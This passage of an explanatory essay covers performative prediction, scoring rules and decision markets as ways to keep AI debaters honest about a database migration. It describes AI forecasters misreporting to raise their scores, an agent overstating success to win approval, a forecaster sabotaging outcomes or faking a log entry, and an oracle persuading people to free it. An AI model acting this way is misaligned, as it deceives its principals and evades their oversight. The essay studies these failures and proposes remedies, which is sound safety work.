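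In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third also fails, because correcting the agent after its mistakes doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal. One idea is to debate many candidate actions before taking any, so that errors appear while they are still harmless. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident that this would be enough, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

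The company can often change the stakes more easily than it can change the debaters. If it keeps the old server running until the end of the month and tests the backup before starting, a failed migration wastes a few hours of work, and the company can then use the outcome to correct the debaters before the next migration.

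## When the forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the event, but Bob's warning of an outage can lead the company to prevent it. Researchers call a forecast performative when announcing it changes the probability of the predicted event.

A forecaster can affect the outcome through three channels:

- People react to the forecast. Depositors who read that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money.
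- The forecast steers the principal's choice of action. If Alice's forecast for tonight beats Bob's for the weekend, the agent migrates tonight.
- The forecaster itself acts. A system that has predicted an outage and also has access to the server can cause one.

Keeping the forecast secret closes the first two channels but not the last.

### Forecasts that survive the reaction

After a forecaster announces a probability r for an event, the event's true probability is f(r). The forecast is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who asked in 1954 when a public prediction could still come true despite changing events. Simon answered with a graph that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The curve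 starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1 on the right, so if it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal at some point, where f(r) = r.

There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

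f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could honestly print any of these numbers about the same bank on the same day. A forecast of 0.9 would be self-fulfilling. It would make a run probable at a bank that would probably have been safe if the newspaper had printed 0.1.

When people act on a forecast, there may be no forecast that remains accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 1/2. Distancing keeps infections low, and without it there are many. A forecast of 0.9, or any other number above 1/2, leads to distancing, so the true chance is 0. A forecast of 0.3, or any other number up to 1/2, leads to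 no distancing, so the true chance is 1.

This doesn't contradict Simon's theorem, because the officials' reaction jumps at 1/2. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that real social reactions are not continuous, so the theorem hardly ever applies. Jumps are easy to produce. Suppose the company calls in an engineer whenever the forecast chance of success is below 0.6, and the engineer raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8. Any forecast below 0.6 then makes the true chance 0.8, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.5, so no forecast can be accurate.

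*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) nevertheless proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions influence events. The proof uses a weaker standard of accuracy, outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a given set of tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. In the Covid case, a forecaster could pick at random between 0.5 and 0.501 for each of many regions. A forecast of 0.5 leads to many infections and a forecast of 0.501 leads to few, so about half the regions have many infections, as predicted. The officials learn nothing from these forecasts. Perdomo stresses that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable.

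### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

For a true probability q, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², as shown earlier. Here q depends on the report r, with q = f(r), so the report affects both the event's uncertainty, q(1 − q), and the squared error, (r − q)². A forecaster can therefore lower its expected loss by making the event more predictable.

The bank run shows how this works. Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic score, which is twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. With two outcomes, this equals 1 minus twice the Brier loss, so it creates the same incentives. The scores below are calculated from their function, since the paper gives only the function and its fixed points.

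| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain gets the best score of any report. The announcement is slightly inaccurate, which adds 0.003 to the Brier loss, but it lowers the uncertainty from 0.09 at the honest forecast of 0.9 to 0.051. The newspaper's AI is therefore rewarded for exaggerating the chance of a run, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

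Small amounts of influence are enough to create this incentive. The penalty for a small misreport grows with its square, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to the misreport itself, so near an honest forecast the gain is larger. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works this out for a model in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early and push prices up. If a share α of the gap between forecast and original probability p carries over, and α is below 1/2, the best report under the Brier score is

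p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose staff prepare less carefully for a migration they expect to fail, so that α is 0.2. If Bob says 0.25, the chance of success at the weekend is 0.25. But he does best by saying 0.167, which lowers the true chance to 0.233. This reduces his expected Brier loss by only about 0.004, but it leaves the principal with a wrong forecast and a migration that is slightly less likely to succeed.

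For tonight's migration, which has a 0.5 chance of success, the formula gives no distortion, because uncertainty is greatest at 0.5 and a small shift in either direction hardly changes it. This no longer holds when α is above 1/2. If α is 0.6, a forecaster who announces that success is certain raises the true chance from 0.5 to 0.8 and cuts its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.2. Announcing that failure is certain would cut the loss by the same amount.

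In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts instead move the true probability towards 1/2. For example, if a newspaper says a candidate is nearly certain to win, the candidate's supporters may stay at home. Suppose the candidate's chance is 0.8 before any forecast. If the forecaster says 0.8, the chance falls to 0.69. The best report under the Brier score is about 0.68, which leaves the candidate with a 0.76 chance. Because the same score rewards exaggeration in one model and understatement in the other, a principal cannot correct for exaggeration without knowing how people react.

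Chan proposes auditing experts and penalizing those found to have misreported. In the weekend example, an expected penalty of five times the squared gap between the report and 0.25 would move Bob's best report from 0.167 to 0.241. Heavier penalties would move it closer to 0.25 but never all the way. Paying a fixed wage and relying only on the audit would make honesty optimal. But the auditor must find out what the expert believed. Investigators can demand documents from a bank, while Chan says it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

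### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these cases are typical. If the reaction function f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the highest expected score. For every strictly proper score, they also construct a reaction function that dampens each change in the forecast, and so has exactly one fixed point, but the forecaster still prefers a different report.

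They then bound the error. Recall that a convex function G, which gives the expected payment for honesty, generates each proper score. For an event with two outcomes, their bound on the best report r comes to

|r − f(r)| ≤ |f′(r)| × |G′(r)| / G″(r)

The slope f′ measures how strongly the forecast influences the event, G′ how much the forecaster gains when the event becomes more or less likely, and G″ how severely the score penalizes misreporting. Under the Brier score, the ratio of G′ to G″ is r − 1/2. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most L points, the error is therefore at most L × |r − 1/2|, which is never more than L/2. Bob's weekend report of 0.167 has the largest error this formula allows at that report, since 0.2 × 0.333 is 0.067, the gap between his report and the true 0.233. By the same formula, the error under the logarithmic score is at most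 about 0.22L, which is another reason for a principal to prefer that score.

With two outcomes, a principal can make the error as small as it likes by setting G′(r) to e^(Kr), which makes the ratio 1/K everywhere, and choosing a large K. But the penalties for misreporting then become very uneven. With L at 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, K must be 50, and a small misreport near 2/3 is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and hardly at all near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

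Such a score also still rewards some fixed points more than others, and it always rewards either the highest or the lowest the most. In the bank run, the version above gives the best score to the forecast near 0.9, while its mirror image gives the best score to the one near 0.1. A principal who knows which outcome it wants can therefore at least choose the version that favours it.

When a forecast has three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. For any such score, some reaction of strength L leads to an error at least roughly proportional to L when L is small. This limit applies, for example, when a principal asks whether a migration will succeed, fail harmlessly or destroy the data.

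To see how large errors might be in practice, the researchers simulated forecasters who know exactly how their forecasts affect the event, using 1,000 random linear reactions for an event with five outcomes. Of these simulations, 948 finished within the time limit. The average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The best forecasts were further from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152. The error correlated only loosely with the strength of the influence (0.31) and depended more on the position of the fixed point.

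These numbers depend on the random reactions, many of which gave the forecaster considerable influence over the event. One company's forecast may have far less influence on its database. The simulated forecasters also maximised their scores perfectly, which real models do not.

### Forecasters that want their action approved

When the forecast steers the choice of action, the forecaster may care about the choice for its own sake. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, model an AI agent that privately knows the chance p that its proposed action will succeed. It reports r, receives a proper score once the outcome is known, and also gains something if the principal approves the action. With the Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximise

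γ × (chance of approval given r) − β(r − p)²

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight of the score.

Suppose a successful migration is worth $100 to the company, a failure costs it $150, and refusing permission costs nothing. The company should then approve any migration with a chance of success above 0.6. Suppose also that it approves every report of 0.6 or more, and that γ is 1 and β is 25. An agent that knows the true chance is 0.5 will report 0.6, because it loses 0.25 for the misreport and gains 1 from the approval. The agent can benefit from overstating the chance by up to 0.2, so the company approves migrations with a chance of success as low as 0.4.

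The company could raise the bar to 0.8. The agent would then find it worthwhile to claim 0.8 only if the true chance were at least 0.6, so the company would make the right decisions. But the agent would report 0.8 for every true chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and the company would need to know how much the agent values approval relative to its score. A debater rewarded for winning the verdict is in much the same position as this agent.

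### Forecasters that can make their forecasts come true

Bob can act on his own forecast if he shares a model with the agent that carries out the migration. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this problem in prediction markets. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may give someone a reason to commit one, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch on time may give an employee a reason to sabotage the launch.

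The Brier score can reward Bob for influencing the migration. After he reports a probability r that it will succeed, his score is −(1 − r)² if it succeeds and −r² if it fails, so success is better for him by 2r − 1. He therefore gains 0.5 by making sure the migration fails if he reported 0.25, and 0.8 by making sure it succeeds if he reported 0.9. He can get a perfect score by planning ahead, reporting 0 and then causing an outage.

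Shi and colleagues work out which proper scores are "principal-aligned", meaning that they never reward a forecaster for doing something the principal would not want. For the migration, a simple solution is to add 1 to Bob's Brier score whenever it succeeds, whatever he forecast. This raises his expected score by p, the probability of success, which his report doesn't affect, so the honest report is still best. Success now scores 2r more than failure, where r is his forecast. Since 2r is never negative, he can't gain by sabotaging the migration.

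They also found that with n forecasters, any aligned mechanism may have to pay about n times as much as an ordinary one. In the example, this is because any forecaster might be the saboteur, so each needs its own bonus. The expense matters less in training, where rewards cost nothing.

A more serious worry with AI debaters is that the bonus depends on the recorded result. If Bob can reach the monitoring log as well as the server, the bonus gives him a reason to fake a success. The bonus also requires the principal to say in advance which outcomes it wants, though Shi and colleagues extend their results to principals whose preferences are uncertain. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2018) points out that the principal in this model only observes what happens and pays. The result therefore does not cover a principal that uses the forecasts to decide when to migrate.

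### How a model could learn to exploit its influence

Training on past events does not reward a model for influencing outcomes through its forecasts, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes four ways a trained model might still come to exploit that influence.

The model might search, comparing several possible forecasts and choosing the one with the highest expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. If its world model includes readers who react to forecasts, this comparison will take their reactions into account.

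Selection might favour models whose forecasts influence outcomes, even if no single training step does. Suppose a company tries ten forecasting models and each month keeps and copies the three with the best records. If one model's gloomy forecasts come true because staff believe them, the company will keep and copy it for its good record, even if nothing in the model represents this effect. Competition between firms selling forecasts could have the same result.

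A model might also generalise badly. From historical data, it could learn either to report the true probability or to say whatever will score best. Both rules give the same answers as long as the forecasts do not affect the outcome, so the training data cannot show which one the model has learned. The answers differ once people use the model and it detects that its forecasts affect what happens.

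Finally, developers might build powerful models without the gradient-based updates used today. Arguments about what those updates reward would then no longer apply.

Hudson warns that in the worst case such systems could push the world towards states that are easy to predict, and notes that a dead person is more predictable than a living one. He describes the four routes as possibilities, and none of them is evidence that a particular model will do this.

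### Forecasting each action separately

In the Covid case, the officials could ask for two forecasts, one for each policy. Boeken and colleagues' forecaster gives many infections a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The officials choose distancing, there are few infections, and both forecasts are accurate. The forecasts still affect which policy the officials choose, but no longer affect what happens under each policy.

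Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables can influence which, an accurate set of conditional forecasts is guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every causal path from the forecast to the outcome. Conditioning on "the agent migrates tonight" is enough if the forecast can change only the choice of night, but not if a pessimistic forecast also leads the company to call in an engineer. The principal then needs four forecasts, covering each of the two nights with and without the engineer. Each further way people might react adds more forecasts, and the principal has to think of all these reactions in advance.

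When a principal can't list the ways people might react to a forecast, they can sometimes ask for a shorter-range one instead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who predicted only the next few weeks, before new policies could have had much effect. For the migration, a forecast of that night's error rate, made after the engineers have gone home, leaves little time for anyone to react.

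Even when accurate forecasts exist, proper scores may not reward them. Suppose the company waits for the weekend if the stated chance for the weekend is at least 0.3, and otherwise migrates tonight. The true chances are still 0.25 for the weekend and 0.5 for tonight. If the forecaster honestly says 0.25 for the weekend, the agent migrates tonight, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster says 0.3 instead, the agent waits, and the expected score is −0.19. The forecaster scores better by misreporting the chance for the action the agent then takes, because the weekend's outcome is easier to predict than tonight's.

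Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalises this. It requires only that an honest forecast of a hard event scores worse than a slightly wrong forecast of an easier one, which in turn scores worse than an honest forecast of the easier event. Here those scores are −0.25, −0.19 and −0.1875. For any scoring rule with this property, there is some way of turning forecasts into actions under which the best report is wrong even about the action taken. The theorem holds both for principals that choose deterministically and for those that give every action some chance of being chosen.

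The principal can avoid the theorem's result by committing to a suitable rule for choosing actions, though a forecaster may still misreport the effects of actions it wants the principal to reject. The principal can also change how it scores forecasters, for example by estimating the forecasting error directly or by making them compete for a fixed total score. Later sections cover the literature on both difficulties.

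### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

A forecast that nobody reads cannot influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a training signal for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume the oracle is clever enough to find an answer that would persuade people to set it free. In their design, a random device hides a small share of the answers from everybody. An automatic system waits until those questions are resolved and rewards the oracle with a proper score. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

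The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 therefore led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it had correctly learned to predict a world without them. (A fixed point for this company would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.)

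When people want a warning, they often want to know what would happen without the forecast. If officials would do nothing without a forecast, the oracle will predict many infections, and the officials can then prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that a forecast of danger should lead people to act so that it turns out wrong, whereas an oracle rewarded for being right might phrase its answer so that the danger comes true. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

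A hidden forecast about the migration can be scored only if the migration still happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the device hides the answer. A company that hides the forecast for tonight must likewise sometimes migrate tonight without reading it. If the company always waits when it has no forecast, nobody will ever score a forecast for tonight.

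Hiding forecasts is harder in a debate because two systems speak. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, since the first would then predict a world in which people read the second's answer. So the company must hide Alice's and Bob's statements together, along with the judge's verdict. The method also discards most of the data. In the earlier example, telling two debaters apart by an error of 0.1 took 384 questions. If the company hides one debate in a hundred, it will need about 38,400.

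There is also some doubt about what the training would produce. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online essay, holds that an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. The essay considers oracles that predict such hypothetical worlds much safer than ordinary ones, but only to the extent that they really do ignore those effects. That depends on which hypothetical world the oracle predicts, how it represents that world internally, and how several such oracles interact.

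### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

The principal may not need to hide anything if training treats each outcome as given. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and moves its next forecast to that frequency. Each step selects the forecast that would have best fitted the observed outcomes, ignoring how a different forecast would have changed them. Once the forecast stops changing, it matches the frequency of runs that follows it, so it is at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent, a gradual version of this procedure, also settles at fixed points under suitable conditions.

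With the bank-run function, a newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0.5 finds a true chance of 0.476, publishes that, finds 0.446, and eventually settles at 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, it finds 0.718 and ends at 0.9. The newspaper is honest in both cases and the training doesn't favour either result, so its starting forecast determines whether the bank has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of a run. In the Covid case the procedure never settles, because a forecast of 1 leads to 0, which leads back to 1.

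A training program that publishes many different forecasts and reinforces those that later score well rewards influence on the outcome, even if its designers never intended it to. In the bank run example, this would push a model that forecasts 0.9 up to 1, and one that forecasts 0.1 down to about 0.03. Reinforcement learning on live questions could work this way if people act on the answers.

Prediction markets also approach fixed points when each trader has little weight, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, because no trader can then gain much by influencing the event. A debate between two systems lacks this safeguard, since each system may have a large effect on the final probability.

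All these methods assume the forecaster can affect the world only through what it says. If Bob can reach the server, he can still cause an outage after the agent has migrated, even if his forecast is conditioned on "the agent migrates tonight". Hiding his forecast does not stop him either, and may help him, because nobody will have read the warning and put an engineer on duty. The company can add the bonus for success to his score, but it is safer to run the migration with a different model and give Bob no access to the server or the log.

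## When only the chosen action's outcome is seen

A company that asks for a separate forecast for each action learns what its debaters expect from migrating the database tonight and from migrating it at the weekend. But the agent will migrate it only once, so the outcome can test only one forecast. A debater can exploit this by lying about the action that the company then rejects. Even when everybody is honest, the forecasts can mislead the company about what each action would cause.

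### Decision markets

Researchers have studied both difficulties mainly in decision markets, where people bet on the results of every action under consideration. A company's board might open one market on its share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the price if she stays. The board takes the action with the higher price, and the market refunds all bets on the other action. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) dates the idea to a post he wrote in April 1996. He calls it futarchy when a government makes its decisions this way, and he writes that organisations have begun to try decision markets only in the last few years.

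In the database case, the final forecasts replace the prices. The agent migrates tonight if the forecast for tonight is higher, and otherwise waits for the weekend. Researchers use the term "decision rule" for the principal's stated way of turning forecasts into a choice.

### A lie that nobody tests

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying. Suppose a single forecaster knows both true chances and receives a Brier score for whichever action the agent takes. If it honestly reports 0.5 for tonight and 0.25 for the weekend, the agent migrates tonight, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If it instead reports 0.2 for tonight, the agent waits, which halves the company's chance of success but raises the forecaster's expected score to −0.1875, because the weekend's outcome is easier to predict.

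The company would find it hard to catch this forecaster. Over many such decisions, a quarter of the weekend migrations succeed, as forecast, and nobody tests the claim about migrating tonight because the agent never does it.

Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, removes the preference for predictable events. But it gives traders a reason to prefer whichever action they have new information about. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows the figure for wind is right but solar's true chance is only 1/3.

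If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader collects for the correction, with an expected gain of 2/9 under the quadratic score. Bob faces the same temptation if he has found an error in the weekend forecast and the company is about to migrate tonight.

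### Accuracy about one action and about all of them

No scoring rule removes the problem if the principal always makes the same choice when it hears the same forecasts. Othman and Sandholm proved that if such a principal scores the forecaster on the forecasts, the action taken and its outcome, the forecaster can sometimes expect to score at least as well by misreporting its forecast for some action.

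To see why, suppose two forecasters both believe that tonight's migration has a 0.5 chance of success, but one believes the weekend's chance is 0.25 and the other believes it is 0.4. Either honest report leads the agent to migrate tonight, and the forecasters agree on the chance that this will succeed. So under any payment rule, each of these two reports has the same expected payment for both forecasters, and no rule can make each forecaster strictly prefer their own honest report to the other's.

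The result does not rule out weaker goals. With a flat fee, an honest report pays as much as any other, but nobody has a reason to be honest. A principal can also settle for accurate forecasts of the action it takes, which help it plan for the consequences but do not ensure a good choice. For example, forecasts of 0.2 for tonight and 0.25 for the weekend are accurate about the action taken but lead to the worse action. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.49 lead to the better action, even though the weekend forecast is badly wrong.

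Othman and Sandholm found payment rules under which a single forecaster, facing two possible outcomes, does best by getting the better action chosen and correctly stating that action's chance of success. The forecaster can still say nearly anything about the other actions. The next section covers remedies of this kind, which need no random choices. A principal that wants honest forecasts for every action must sometimes take each one.

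### Taking every action with some probability

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that the remedy has two parts. The principal uses the final forecasts to assign each action a nonzero probability and draws an action at random according to those probabilities. The principal then divides the forecaster's score by that action's probability.

Suppose the company gives the action with the higher forecast a 90 percent chance and the other a 10 percent chance. An honest forecaster's expected score is

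0.9 × (−0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.1875 / 0.1) = −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375

The probabilities cancel, so a 50–50 draw would give the same total. A forecaster that reports 0.2 for tonight can still make the agent more likely to wait, but this no longer raises its expected score. The misreport adds a penalty of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, which brings the expected score to −0.5275.

Randomising without the division still rewards lying. With the same 90–10 draw and ordinary Brier scores, the liar's expected score is about −0.203, higher than the honest forecaster's, which is about −0.244.

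Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones count for more. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

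In a market with several forecasters, the remedy works for every decision rule that gives each action some chance of being chosen, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule can work. With a single forecaster there are technical exceptions, but the 2014 paper shows that they cover only isolated forecasts and are unlikely to be useful. The principal can choose the exact probabilities after hearing the final forecasts, provided the forecasters trust it to give every action a chance and to divide the scores correctly.

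The proof covers only one report at a time, so a debater who speaks more than once may still mislead its opponent first and earn a reward for correcting the error later, as in an ordinary prediction market. The proof also assumes that forecasters don't care which action the principal takes. This assumption fails if Alice also earns a reward whenever the judge sides with her.

### The price of a random choice

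If the agent waits 10 percent of the time, the company's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.475. The company can reduce this loss by making the draw more lopsided, but then the forecaster's reward becomes much noisier. The table shows this for an honest forecaster.

| Chance of waiting | Chance of success | Multiplier on the weekend's score | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
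| 50% | 0.375 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.475 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.4975 | 100 | 2.84 |

A principal that pays real money also needs a budget for the rare large payments. Chen and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. They advise making the best action as likely as the budget allows. Under the Brier score, one forecast can improve on another by at most 1, so a principal that can afford to lose 20 units should take each action at least 5 percent of the time.

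*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the scheme for people who would rather trade contracts than report probabilities. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of waiting, a contract on the weekend migration pays $10 when the agent waits and the migration succeeds. With a 25 percent chance of success if the agent waits, the contract is worth 0.1 × 0.25 × $10, or $0.25, so its price still matches the chance of success. Traders pay when they buy and get no refund if the agent migrates tonight. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds an insurance scheme that moves the risk of a large payout from the market's creator to a third party.

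Giving a reward of 100 in training is no harder than giving a reward of 1, but the noise still slows learning, and the failed migrations are real. Exposing an error of 0.1 in a weekend forecast takes about 300 weekend outcomes, by the formula for telling two debaters apart. Each weekend migration lowers the chance of success by 0.25, so the company can expect about 75 extra failures. If it waits for the weekend 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, it needs 30,000 migrations instead of 3,000 to collect those outcomes, but the number of extra failures is the same.

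The method also lets an agent take the best action less often when it has more actions to choose from. An agent with 20 possible plans that gives each at least a 1 percent chance can take the best one at most 81 percent of the time. An agent that chooses among thousands of possible commands could hardly use the method at all.

### Following an unwelcome draw

Suppose the debate convinces everyone that the agent should migrate tonight, but the random draw tells it to wait. The debaters have already given their forecasts, so the company gains nothing for this migration by obeying the draw and has good reason to draw again. But if the debaters expect it to redraw, they won't expect the weekend forecast to be tested, and they lose their incentive to be honest about it. Chen and colleagues concede that the principal's promise to obey the draw may not be credible.

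A company that makes many similar decisions can build a reputation for obeying the draw, and can let a program make the draw and start the migration without asking anyone. Both are reasonable when the worse action would waste a few hours of work, but not when one of the actions might delete the only copy of the company's records. A rule that gave such an action a 1 percent chance of being chosen would be reckless to follow, and it would not motivate the debaters if they expected the company to ignore it.

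### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids choosing the action by random draw by scoring forecasts against something the principal can observe for every action. In the basic version, the principal keeps its own evidence about the actions secret while forecasters predict it. The principal then scores their predictions, combines them with its evidence, and always takes the action that looks best. A forecaster's score doesn't depend on the action taken, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the choice.

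For example, the company could run two trial migrations on copies of the database, one under tonight's expected load and one under the weekend's, and seal the results. In the paper's simulations, a signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If the trials are equally reliable, an honest debater gives tonight's trial a 0.5 chance of passing and the weekend trial about 0.417. The company can recover each migration's chance of success by multiplying the reported chance by 3 and subtracting 1, which gives 0.5 for tonight and 0.25 for the weekend.

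The company then opens the results. If the trial for tonight failed and the trial for the weekend passed, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of success tonight from 0.5 to 0.33 and raises the chance of success at the weekend from 0.25 to 0.4. In that case the company should wait for the weekend, even though the debaters were right to prefer tonight given what they knew.

A principal without evidence of its own can recruit an adviser, pay the adviser a share of its profit, and have the other forecasters predict the adviser's evidence. It can also ask two people for their evidence and reward them for agreeing, with a correction that stops them from always giving the same answer. Wang and Pfeiffer tested only the basic version, in a simulation where the forecasters learned from their scores and the principal learned from the outcomes of its choices. The group performed nearly as well as an ideal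 reasoner who had all the evidence.

The sealed trial has the same weaknesses as other stand-ins. The conversion triples every error in the reports, and it is valid only if the trial's result is independent of the debaters' evidence, given the true outcome. If the copied database and the debaters' test results both leave out the same heavy users, an honest debater will predict that the trial will pass, and the company will interpret this as a prediction that the migration will succeed.

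### What a choice reveals

In the cases so far, the forecasters could gain by lying. Decision markets have another fault even when nobody lies, because the principal's choice of an action can reveal something about that action's chances of success.

Suppose the debaters give their forecasts at noon. At six, the supplier of the new server will tell the company whether it can replace a faulty part before the weekend. A weekend migration is certain to succeed if the supplier can replace the part and certain to fail if it can't. The chance that it can is 0.25, so the overall chance of success for a weekend migration is still 0.25. A migration tonight has a 0.5 chance either way. The company decides at eight, and waits only if the supplier can replace the part.

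At noon, Bob has to state the chance of success given that the agent waits. He knows that the agent will wait only after good news, so his honest answer is 1. His honest answer for migrating tonight is 0.5. Later observation will confirm both forecasts, since every weekend migration will succeed. But a manager who reads them at noon and immediately commits the company to migrating at the weekend has only a 0.25 chance of success.

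Bob's forecast of 1 is a conditional probability, the chance of success in cases where the agent waits. The manager needed the causal effect, which is the chance of success if someone makes the agent wait regardless of the news. A proper scoring rule rewards Bob for the conditional probability, because the company scores the forecast only when the agent waits. Medicine has the same problem. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and they smoke less. Randomised trials suggest taking vitamin D lowers the risk slightly, if at all.

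### The dispute over futarchy

The medical comparison comes from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, in which the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that a decision maker can't learn from conditional markets what an action will cause. A 2015 essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had already made this objection to futarchy, and Dynomight had compared conditional markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Hanson also listed the problem, as "decision selection bias," among the potential difficulties in his slides for a talk called *Conditional Markets*.

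Dynomight's best-known example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 percent chance that side is heads. For each coin, people trade contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the contracts on the other.

A trader should prefer coin A, with a 60 percent chance of heads, to coin B, with a 59 percent chance, but will pay more for a contract on B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, they will bid its price down, the organiser won't flip it, and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay. When a user of the prediction site Manifold ran such a market, traders pushed coin B up to about 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing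 debate*.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout scheme can fix a market that cancels its bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about what happens if the bets stand and disagree only about what would have happened if they were cancelled. Every bet is then worth the same to both traders, even though they hold different beliefs about the action. The argument closely resembles the one behind Othman and Sandholm's result, and a principal can avoid the problem in the same way, by giving every action some chance of being chosen.

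In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in the coin markets are badly biased. He says this happens because someone reveals information after traders set a price but before the decision. In the Manifold market, the organiser revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before closing, and the bias was gone by the time the market closed. But Dynomight had also described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision, and Hanson accepts that prices there are biased too. In that version, each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. Until one of these happens, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents, because each is equally likely to happen first. If the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

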